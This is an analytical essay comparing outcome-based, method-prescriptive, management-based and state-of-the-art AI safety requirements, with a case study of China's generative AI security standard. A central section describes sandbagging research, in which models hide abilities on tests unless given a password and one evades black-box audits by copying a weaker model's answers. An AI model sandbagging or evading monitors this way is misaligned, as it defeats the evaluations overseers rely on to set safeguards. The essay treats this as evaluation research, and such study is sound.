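# Outcome-based and method-prescriptive AI safety requirements, and which of them bring new research into use

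## How safety research becomes developer practice, and where rules come in

Governments, standards bodies and sometimes companies themselves set AI safety requirements for developers, to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A method-prescriptive requirement names the technique a developer must use, while an outcome-based one states the result to reach and leaves the technique open. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give an example from near each end of the range between these two types. The method-prescriptive example is a rule that developers must fine-tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people prefer. The outcome-based example is a principle that AI systems should be safe and secure.

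The choice between outcome-based and method-prescriptive requirements matters because AI safety science is young. Researchers keep publishing new ways to test and restrain models, and the wording of a requirement can affect whether anyone else uses them.

### Developers, tests and safeguards

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Schuett and colleagues define frontier systems as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. That definition will not become outdated, but people can disagree about which systems meet it. Courts need a more precise definition, and California's legislature provided one in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the act covers models whose training took more than 10^26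 arithmetic operations and places extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The training threshold is easy to check but will become outdated.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from risk assessment. Risk assessment determines which harms matter and how much of them an organisation will accept. Evaluation then checks whether the failures happen, how often and under what conditions.

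In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system do what it should not, for instance by rewording a request it has refused. A red team looks for failures that are not covered by an ordinary evaluation, which scores the system on a fixed set of tasks.

Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do before recording its test score. Better prompts, extra tools and a little additional training can all raise the score, so a test without elicitation may show only a lower bound on the model's abilities.

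Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from causing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, groups them by when they act: during training (such as removing hazardous data), during use (filtering requests and answers), or afterwards (using watermarks and similar tools to help trace what a model produced). None is reliable alone, and the review suggests that developers may need to combine several.

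Developers usually connect tests to safeguards with an if-then promise. If an evaluation finds that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, the developer adds tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. A test that underestimates a model's capabilities can therefore lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. In 2025 several developers applied the stricter measures as a precaution because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had passed the threshold.

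### Where a requirement can sit

| Layer | Who writes it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Binding, usually with penalties |
| Regulator's guidance | The agency that applies the statute | Usually not binding in itself, though it signals how the agency will read the law |
| Code of practice | Experts, officials and companies, often under a statute | Usually voluntary, but following it can help to show compliance |
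| Technical standard | A standards body or national institute | Voluntary until a law or contract points to it |
| Company framework | The developer | A promise, unless a statute makes it enforceable |

A requirement to test a model can leave open what the tests should contain and how much testing is enough. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the act specifies little about what such an evaluation should contain. The EU's 2025 code of practice gives further guidance. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but does not define how much testing is enough. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration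 calls for evidence suited to the particular use, but sets no performance threshold.

So developers in these regimes largely choose their own tests, and their choices differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates the safety frameworks of twelve companies. xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, while NVIDIA grades models from one to five and sends those with the highest grade to an independent committee for approval.

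The layers also depend on one another. SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own framework and comply with it, and Lawfare notes that the framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published account of its tests on a new model) refers to a single compliance framework that covers both the California act and the EU code. Once a company writes a technique into its framework, the statute can make that technique compulsory for the company, even if no legislator has heard of it.

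### The stages of research uptake

Research uptake is the process by which a method from a safety paper becomes part of a developer's routine work. After publication, one developer tries the method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is at about this stage. Models often recognise conventional tests as tests, so the paper's method simulates everyday use instead. On OpenAI's GPT-5.2, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use, much closer than with traditional evaluations.

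If the trial goes well, the developer makes the method routine and runs it on each release without debating it again. Later, regulators and peers may expect it of everyone. In Europe, Article 55 already requires model evaluation as a general practice, but hardly any particular evaluation is expected of every developer. Eventually a better method replaces the old one.

That last step deserves as much attention as the first adoption, because AI tests quickly become less useful. El Filali and Bedar describe benchmarks that go from impossible to solved within months. Safety tests have the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored in the range of concern on a test of its ability to run influence campaigns. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning that it had little room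 left to distinguish between strong models.

If a regulator had made that influence test compulsory when it was new, every developer would have run it, including those that didn't want to. That would have been a real gain, but they would also still be running it, using staff who could be building its successor. A rule can speed up a method's first adoption and also block its replacement, so anyone who counts only first adoptions will judge such a rule a success.

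### Catching a model that hides its abilities

A model that conceals what it can do during a test is sandbagging. This defeats the if-then promise because the test doesn't show that the "if" condition has been met. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to see whether testers could detect sandbagging. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could add harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

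In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of deception. It got one model in five right and suspected all three honest ones. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did badly against Cedar. The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce a weaker model's answer probabilities, so its mistakes looked like a real lack of ability.

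The second phase gave the blue team 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test it tried, the team fine-tuned the model on one correct worked answer and ran the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, which showed that it had been holding back. Training would probably have exposed Oak too, since later analysis found a gain of 35 percentage points on the one test where Oak held back, but the team had no time to set up training for that kind of task. By the end, it had identified two of the five models.

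Training on demonstrations is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Training on a single demonstration brought out full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also raised the honest model Baobab's score on one test by ten points, and the blue team continued to accuse Baobab of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers investigate whether such training is feasible for their dangerous-capability tests. They note that the study covered only ten models and one blue team, and that its artificial sandbaggers may reveal their full abilities more easily than real ones would.

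Competing methods have already appeared. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. With it, the two sandbaggers from the British contest reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, against 15.8% for comparable models that do not sandbag. The paper presents this as a signal where existing methods found none. That seems unfair to the earlier work, since the probes had pointed to Cedar and the training had exposed it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looks for signs of sandbagging in the pattern of a model's answers. When told to underperform on multiple-choice questions, the small model Llama-3-8B put 31.8% of its answers on option E and 26.1% on option F. A model trained as Cedar was, to copy a weaker model's answers, might not favour particular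 options in this way.

Anthropic's current practice is simpler than any of this. For Mythos 5.1 it ran what it calls a "lightweight black-box audit", in which a grader model scored 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cyber tests for signs of sandbagging. None scored above one out of ten. The process closely follows earlier system cards, and the company's April 2026 card already had a section for it, so the check is routine at Anthropic. Cedar got past methods of this kind.

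The audit still has some value. The red team trained Cedar to hide, but a model that had to reason its way to sandbagging might leave traces in its transcripts. However, according to the same system card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, so a clean transcript is weaker evidence that it isn't sandbagging. Anthropic has a newer tool that translates internal activations into plain language. In the card, Anthropic reports using it on transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, but the section on sandbagging mentions neither the tool nor the training that Taylor and colleagues recommend.

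Moving from the audit to training-based elicitation would take a developer a lot of work. The contest took 240 person-hours, or 48 per model, not counting preparation. Someone has to supply a correct worked answer for every test, and open-ended research tasks may not have one. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's work can also disrupt the way it reasons. An outside evaluator needs permission to train the model. Someone also has to investigate each of the Baobabs.

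Better elicitation also has a less obvious drawback for the developer. It tends to raise dangerous-capability scores, and under the developer's own if-then promise, a higher score can mean stricter safeguards or a later release. A company that adopts the better test takes on this risk, while a competitor using the old test carries on as before. *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that without regulation, safety research can give reckless labs the lead, because cautious labs adopt safety methods and slow down while reckless labs do not.

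The argument assumes that safety methods slow developers down, but some help them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls doubts about reliability and security a leading bottleneck to the adoption of AI agents, so research that settles those doubts helps sales. Customers probably wouldn't pay for some other safety methods, such as checking whether a model deliberately underperforms on a weapons test.

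Developers also have a legitimate reason to wait. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models may be unlikely to evade even basic monitoring, and Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. A sensible safety team could decide to use its 48 hours per model for other work.

### Two simple answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how to encourage or enforce the adoption of safety measures among the gaps in the evidence. Even so, people give two short answers to the question of which way of writing a requirement gets a method like this into use and lets developers drop it when a better one arrives.

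One view is that rules favour new methods when they let developers choose how to comply. Techniques change faster than legislators can follow, and a developer who is free to choose can switch as soon as something better appears. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes the point about speed in defending laws that require transparency without prescribing technique, and the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that a premature response can entrench ineffective policies, and they describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government checks the claims. On this view, a law that prescribed transcript audits in early 2025 would have tied developers to a method that a red team defeated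 later that year.

The other answer is that developers use only the methods that rules name, so a regulator that wants them to train models on worked answers before trusting a low score has to write that into the rule. Adopting a method takes the developer money and time, the public gets most of the benefit, and a loosely worded duty lets each company keep doing what it already does. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants federal minimum standards that define an adequate company framework. Neither goes as far as asking for a list of compulsory techniques.

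Each answer rests on a claim about developers, and the two claims are compatible. Schuett and colleagues assume both that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices and that their incentives are out of line with the public interest.

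## Four kinds of safety requirement and how to tell them apart

Some of the requirements already in force neither name a technique, test or procedure, as a method-prescriptive requirement does, nor state a result, as an outcome-based one does. SB 53's duty on large developers to follow their own frameworks is an example. A comparison of ways to write AI safety rules therefore needs at least two more kinds of requirement:

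- A management-based requirement obliges a developer to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it.
- A state-of-the-art duty obliges a developer to use methods at the current front of research and practice, whatever they are at the time.

### Means or ends, near the harm or far from it

In the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a committee studying high-hazard industries adapted a scheme by the law professor Cary Coglianese. The scheme separates commands about means (take or avoid an action) from commands about ends (reach or avoid a result). It also separates micro-level commands, which target one contributor to a harm, from macro-level commands, which target the harm itself. The examples below come from the committee.

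| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro: one contributor to the harm | Install a particular type of valve | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a certain level |
| Macro: the harm itself | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

American car regulation works at both levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates crash safety through hundreds of separate standards for features such as lighting, braking and stability. For fuel economy, it sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet, and the manufacturer decides on weight, engine size and aerodynamics.

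Method-prescriptive requirements belong in the micro-means cell and management-based requirements in the macro-means cell. Outcome-based requirements cover both cells of the "ends" column, and it matters a good deal how far the required result is from the harm. A macro-ends requirement usually works through liability or penalties after something has gone wrong. The National Academies note that firms may underestimate this liability and that bankruptcy can limit it. They add that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic. A biological attack is that sort of harm. An outcome-based AI requirement therefore has to specify an earlier result that an inspector can examine before release, and whoever chooses that result needs to understand what leads to the harm.

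Management-based requirements are less flexible than they sound. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by whether they apply at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work, and management-based rules apply at the planning stage. In the United States, for example, a meat processor must follow a food safety system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). The processor identifies the points in its production process where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each, and writes down how it will monitor the limits and correct failures. Regulators let the processor choose the limits but require the analysis and the plan, even if the processor would prefer to manage hazards differently. Some regulators call these rules "performance-based", a term more often used for emissions limits, but the National Academies consider them prescriptive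 because firms must manage themselves in a particular way.

Coglianese's scheme has no category for the state-of-the-art duty. The duty is a command about means, since the developer must use certain methods, but nobody has written down which ones.

### Precise or vague

Lawyers draw an older distinction between rules and standards (or principles). A speed limit is a rule, because the legislature settles its content in advance. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a police officer or a court decides afterwards what was reasonable.

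A requirement can be precise or vague whether it prescribes a method or an outcome. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop with regulators and researchers, describes two ways to make a railway control the plants beside its track. The regulator can require the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both requirements specify outcomes, so the railway can mow, spray or dig. Only the three-foot requirement is precise enough to be a rule in the lawyers' sense. Methods can also be precise, such as "fine-tune the model on one correct worked answer", or vague, such as "carry out appropriate testing".

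People confuse the contrast between outcomes and methods with the contrast between vague and precise requirements, probably because the usual examples differ in both respects. Schuett and colleagues' rule about reinforcement learning from human feedback prescribes a precise method, while their principle that AI systems should be safe and secure sets a vague outcome. If developers innovated more under the principle, nobody could tell whether it was because they could choose their technique or because the goal was undefined. The same confusion can make an objection to vagueness look like an objection to outcomes. Coglianese and Nash report that some firms dislike loosely worded outcomes because these give regulators too much discretion over enforcement, but a precise outcome would meet that objection.

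On this second contrast, a state-of-the-art duty is a vague command about method. Its appeal is that what it requires can change without an amendment, but someone has to decide what it requires at any given time.

### One risk, four clauses

Suppose a legislature wants to reduce the risk that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. It could write any of the following clauses (the figure in the outcome-based one is invented).

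| Kind | Clause |
|---|---|
| Method-prescriptive | Before release, the developer must fine-tune the model on one correct worked answer for each task in its biological-weapons test and run the test again. It must screen every request and answer with a classifier trained to detect weapons content. |
| Outcome-based | A novice using the developer's service must be no more than five percentage points likelier to complete the steps towards a listed pathogen than a novice with only an internet search. |
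| Management-based | The developer must identify how its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, write a plan to control those risks, follow the plan, and review it every six months. |
| State-of-the-art | The developer must assess and reduce the risk that its model helps a novice make a biological weapon, using methods that reflect the state of the art at the time of release. |

Under the method-prescriptive clause, the developer's staff write the worked answers, train the model, repeat the test and switch on the classifier. An inspector asks for the training logs and both sets of scores, and checks that the classifier is running. This may take a few days and requires little knowledge of biology. But the inspector has no grounds to object if the model is still dangerous afterwards. If researchers later find a better way to bring out hidden abilities, the developer may add it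 but must still use the old one.

The outcome-based clause requires far more work from both the developer and the inspector. The developer has to estimate how much its service helps novices, perhaps by giving volunteers harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. It can then lower the figure however it likes, for example by removing hazardous training data, filtering answers or vetting customers. The inspector has to judge whether the volunteers were novices and whether the harmless tasks were similar enough to the dangerous ones. A trial may also need many volunteers. If 10% of those with only an internet search succeeded, it would need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% among those using the service (at the usual 5% significance level).

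Much of the developer's freedom under that clause depends on the word "service". If the clause covered only the model, filters and customer checks would no longer count, and the developer would have to change the model itself. An essay in The Regulatory Review describes the same effect in car emissions. A limit on every car leaves a manufacturer much less room than a limit on its fleet's average, though both are performance standards, the usual American term for outcome-based requirements.

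Under the management-based clause, the developer lists the ways its model could help, assigns a control to each, and keeps records. The inspector checks that the plan has the required parts and that the records match it. Judging whether the plan is good takes expertise that the National Academies say agencies may lack. A developer could write a complete plan and follow it exactly, but still have chosen weak controls. Food inspectors have some protection against this because they are allowed to take their own samples from a HACCP plant. An AI inspector would need the right to test the model to have similar protection.

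The state-of-the-art clause requires the developer to survey the research, decide which methods are state of the art, and record why it left others out. The inspector has to repeat the survey and may well disagree with the developer. Taylor and colleagues, for instance, asked developers only to investigate training on worked answers. One inspector could consider such training state of the art in 2026, while another could say that a method becomes state of the art when several developers use it routinely. Under the second reading, the clause would do nothing to get a method adopted for the first time.

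### Hard cases

A rule might require a model to refuse 98% of the requests in a named benchmark. This rule is outcome-based for safeguards, because the developer can train the model or add filters to reach 98%, but method-prescriptive for evaluation, because it names the test. The score may be a poor measure of risk, and developers can tune a model to the test. Developers could be eager to use a better filter, but a researcher who built a better benchmark would first have to persuade the regulator to accept it.

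Coglianese and Nash note that a requirement's flexibility depends on the goal one compares it with. A duty to prevent injuries from plane crashes lets an airline choose almost any way of preventing them. A duty to have enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly also specifies an outcome, but it leaves much less choice about how to prevent injuries. One regulation can also prescribe both a method and an outcome. The US Federal Railroad Administration requires train cars to have parts that absorb the force of a crash, and it separately sets how much force those parts must absorb in crash tests.

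Some outcome requirements leave no real choice of method. In The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese cite guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget that it is misleading to call something a performance standard if there is "only one feasible way to meet it". They add that such a standard has no advantage over an order to do that one thing. The Mercatus Center quotes a similar remark from a 1988 court case, *Wood v. General Motors*, that a requirement that drivers be able to see in the dark is not very different from a requirement that cars have lights.

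OMB's test is right for costs on the day a rule takes effect, but it seems too strict for research uptake, because the number of feasible methods can grow. A car with a thermal camera and a screen might satisfy the duty to let drivers see in the dark, but it would break a duty to have lights. Similarly, a rule that a model must have no detailed knowledge of certain pathogens might today leave developers only one workable method, removing the material from the training data. If researchers found a reliable way to delete knowledge from a finished model, developers could switch to it without asking anyone, which a rule that named data removal would not allow.

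A requirement to "conduct red-teaming", with no further detail, is method-prescriptive because even a developer with a better method would have to do some red-teaming. It would make a company that did no red-teaming start doing some. But it is so vague that two employees could satisfy it in an afternoon, and an inspector could hardly call their effort too small.

A compute threshold is usually not a safety requirement. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations determines which developers have duties, and no developer breaks the law by crossing it. Coglianese and Nash distinguish between performance as the content of a command and performance as a trigger for stricter requirements. The threshold is a trigger that uses training compute as a proxy for capability. If a legislature instead banned training runs above 10^26 operations, the ban would be a command about means, because it would prohibit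 an action.

As written in statute, the duty to follow one's own published framework is management-based. The developer's specific obligations depend on what it wrote in the framework, which could be a named audit, a limit on risk or a promise to keep up with research. The developer can add a new technique by amending the framework, and it can drop a demanding one just as quickly unless the statute restricts amendments. A developer that expects a regulator to enforce the framework also has a reason to promise less in it.

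### The argument for leaving methods open

The case that open methods favour innovation has four premises.

1. Safety methods will keep improving after the legislature has written the rule. The evidence for this is good. The contest that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025 exposed weaknesses in transcript checks that developers still use.
2. A developer bound to a named method gains little by finding a better one. The National Academies support this, since they see little flexibility in such rules short of a waiver or repeal. An equivalence clause, which lets a firm use another method if it shows comparable results, would weaken the premise. How much it weakens it depends on how hard the showing is, and that is an open question.
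3. A developer free to choose its method will look for safer ones. This is open. The advantage that Bennear and Coglianese describe is that firms can pick the *least costly* way to reach the required result, and the cheapest method need not be the safest.
4. The regulator can tell whether the developer has reached the outcome. This is open too, and for biological weapons it is doubtful.

If all four hold, outcome-based requirements should bring new methods into use sooner than method-prescriptive ones.

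The best reply is that developers will innovate, but not necessarily in ways that improve safety. Bennear and Coglianese cite a study of New Zealand's building standards, which set outcomes for durability and stability but not for weatherproofing. Builders used the freedom to adopt new methods and cheaper materials that met the code but let in rain, and as many as tens of thousands of homes rotted. A defender of leaving methods open can answer that the regulator should have added the missing outcome. That works if regulators know which outcomes to list, but with a new kind of AI model they may not.

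### The argument for naming methods

The case that named methods secure adoption needs five premises.

1. Some safety methods cost a developer more than they earn it. This is true of at least some, such as better tests for hidden dangerous abilities.
2. Under an open duty, developers will mostly keep the methods they have. This is open. The stricter safeguards that several developers applied as a precaution in 2025 count against it.
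3. An inspector can easily check whether a developer used a named method. The National Academies list this among the advantages of micro-means rules, and it is the firmest premise here, provided that the rule describes the method precisely.
4. The regulator will name a method that works. This is open. Participants in Coglianese and Nash's workshop warned that a prescribed method can be a "fig leaf" over uncertainty, because nobody may have examined how well it performs.
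5. The regulator will replace the method when a better one appears. This is also open, and it depends on how quickly regulators revise their rules.

If these premises hold, a method-prescriptive requirement leads every developer, including reluctant ones, to use a good method routinely and later to adopt its successor.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI safety has few methods good enough for a regulator to require. Coglianese and Nash suggest that regulators might prefer design standards where the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. Frontier AI is plausibly high-risk, but most of its safeguards are not known to work well. Someone who favours prescribing methods could reply that an imperfect test on every model is better than a good test on a few. That is a persuasive argument for getting a first test adopted, but it doesn't help with replacing that test,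 since the regulator still has to notice a better one and require it instead.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether an inspector can measure the result. If so, a developer with weak methods will fail the inspection even if the rule doesn't name stronger ones, so there is much less reason to name any. If not, an outcome-based requirement may change very little, while a named method at least gives the inspector something to check. Coglianese (2017) warns in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that outcome-based rules can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

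Few studies have directly compared the two designs. Coglianese and Nash's team looked for systematic studies of performance standards against other kinds of rule. They asked the workshop participants, searched the academic literature, and asked an international mailing list on regulation, but found none. American agencies had been under presidential orders to prefer performance standards since the early 1990s, and in 2011 President Obama told them to use these standards whenever feasible. Writing after that, Bennear and Coglianese still knew of no systematic study that compared the costs and benefits of uniform performance standards with those of prescribed methods for the same problem.

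## China's generative AI security standard as a rule that names its methods

China's national standard for generative AI specifies how many test questions a developer should write, how many to sample, and what score its model should reach. It supports a registration process that nearly a thousand services had completed by mid-2026, so it shows what can happen when a regulator names methods on a large scale.

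### From the interim measures to the national standard

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other departments issued interim measures for generative AI services. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* notes that the measures left the process and criteria for that assessment unclear.

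To fill the gap, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released a draft in October 2023 and the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on 29 February 2024. This text, usually called TC260-003, was a "technical document", which ranks below a national standard. A draft national standard followed in May 2024. The Standardization Administration of China issued the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it came into force on 1 November 2025. The drafters included state bodies, universities and many of the companies that would have to comply, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek.

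Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated both texts. Its translators mostly write "safety" where the official English title has "security", because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either.

### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. Companies may choose whether to follow a recommended standard, but they must follow one marked only "GB", according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). However, a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the generative AI standard describes much of what the regulator wants to see.

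Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. A company first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the product is a generative model open to the public, the authorities then begin a second, much harder process. The company submits a self-assessment report, its service agreement, data annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

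Angela Huyue Zhang calls this procedure a registration, while Matt Sheehan considers it closer to a licence because regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's reading fits the procedure better, and it also explains how a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid. A company that saw no use for a keyword list would still have to submit one.

Following the standard doesn't guarantee acceptance, since officials also run their own unpublished tests. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often ask for more than the standard specifies. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase advises clients to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, while the standard specifies 2,000. Companies also have a financial reason to register. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes cities and districts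 that require registration for research grants and computing subsidies.

### What a developer has to do

The standard starts from a list of 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as the right to privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

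Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, supplier or open dataset, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content falls under any of the first 29 risks, the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples again and discards the source if the share is above 5%. The developer then filters all the remaining data using keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods.

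Next the developer builds its tools. The 2025 text gives these minimum sizes:

| Tool | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Test questions for generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
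| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 20 for each listed topic, such as China's political system, history, gender and health | Monthly |

The fourth set tests whether a model avoids trouble by refusing everything. A chatbot that refused a tenth of the questions sampled from this set would fail.

The developer then samples its filtered data and its model's answers:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
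|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% |
| Answers to test questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions not to refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

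After launch, the developer must monitor what users type, employ enough staff to watch over the service, and repeat the assessment after important updates. Bit Wise points out that the 2024 draft gave little idea of which updates count as important, and the final text doesn't define them either.

Like the refusal benchmark among the hard cases above, the 90% pass mark is outcome-based for safeguards and method-prescriptive for evaluation. But here the developer writes the questions and can grade the answers. A body involved in drafting the standard helped create one set of sample questions, which went on sale as a supplement. According to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the set tests whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

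### Binding text or informative annex

The figures barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but most of them moved to a different part of the document.

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The 31 risks | Normative annex (part of the requirements) | Informative annex (for reference) |
| 5% limit on data sources | Main text | Main text |
| 90% pass mark for answers | Main text | Main text |
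| Sample sizes, refusal pass marks | Main text | Informative annex |
| Sizes of keyword library and question sets | Main text, mostly as recommendations | Informative annex |
| Checks on answers | By hand, by keyword and by classifier | By hand and by "technical means" |
| Equivalence clause | Yes | No |
| Advanced AI risks | One sentence | None |

The assessment methods are therefore now in an informative annex. The Chinese original, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels both annexes *ziliaoxing*, "informative". In principle, a developer could reach 90% on a test of its own design and still meet the requirements in the main text.

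That freedom is limited because the main text defines a passing answer as one that contains none of the 31 risks, and only the annex lists them. A note beside the pass mark also refers the reader to the annex for the test. According to ChinaTalk's account of registration, companies still prepare a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, so the figure still matters in practice even though the annex is formally for reference and the standard is formally voluntary.

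The 2024 equivalence clause was weaker than its wording suggests. A provider could use a different measure if it proved that the measure had the same safety effect, but it still had to record the item as "does not conform". One such entry reduced the overall result from "fully met" to "partially met", so a developer that used a better method would have had a worse-looking report than a competitor that followed the text. The 2025 standard has no such clause. A method that is only for reference shouldn't need an exemption, though a company might still have found the clause useful when dealing with an official who used a checklist.

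Some of the changes make it easier to replace a method. TC260-003 required separate checks of the model's answers by keyword and by classifier. The 2025 annex merges them into one check by "technical means such as keywords and classification models", so a developer with a good classifier can stop scoring answers by keyword. That change took fourteen months from one final text to the next. The new standard also requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It lists machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing something a model has learned, as one possible remedy. Naming a technique as an example can bring it to developers' attention without requiring them to use it.

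Companies had some influence on the revisions. TC260-003 barred providers from building on another company's base model unless that model was registered in China, which threatened start-ups that used Meta's Llama. Geopolitechs reports that the committee dropped the clause after many objections from industry. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* reports that the first version also called for a blacklist of data sources, which later drafts omitted.

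### What a 90% pass mark measures

Suppose a model gives a safe answer to exactly 90% of the questions a developer might draw, and the developer draws 1,000 at random. The number of safe answers follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. The model needs at least 900 safe answers to pass, so it passes about 53% of the time.

A model that is safe on 88% of the questions averages 880 safe answers in a sample of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 10.3. To pass, it has to score almost two standard deviations above that average, which happens about 3% of the time. A model that is safe on 92% passes about 99% of the time. A sample of 1,000 is therefore large enough to tell fairly similar models apart.

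The standard calls for two such checks, one by hand and one by software. If the samples were independent and both graders judged alike, the 90% model would pass both about 28% of the time. But neither version of the standard limits how many times a developer may retry. With ten independent samples, the 88% model has roughly a one in four chance of passing a single check at least once.

A more serious weakness is that the pass mark applies to the whole sample. A set of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about terrorism, so a model that failed all 50 and answered everything else safely would score about 97.5% and pass comfortably. The annex sets no pass mark for single risks, so developers who want to know how a model handles terrorism would have to check that score separately.

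The score also only estimates how the model does on that set of questions. It doesn't measure how the model handles topics the questions leave out, or more determined users. Even on the listed topics, 1,000 questions can't rule out rare failures. Bit Wise notes that the test uses plain questions and answers, with no attempt to trick the model into an answer it should refuse. The annex doesn't call for elicitation either, so a developer could pass without learning whether its model has a hidden ability.

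### How developers have responded

The CAC had registered 190 models by August 2024. By 30 June 2026, 988 services were registered, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* by AppInChina, a vendor. A further 598 applications that run on a registered model had gone through a simpler process. If the filing requirements were applied as Bit Wise and ChinaTalk describe, several hundred developers now have a keyword list, a set of test questions and a written self-assessment, including many that would never have published a safety framework.

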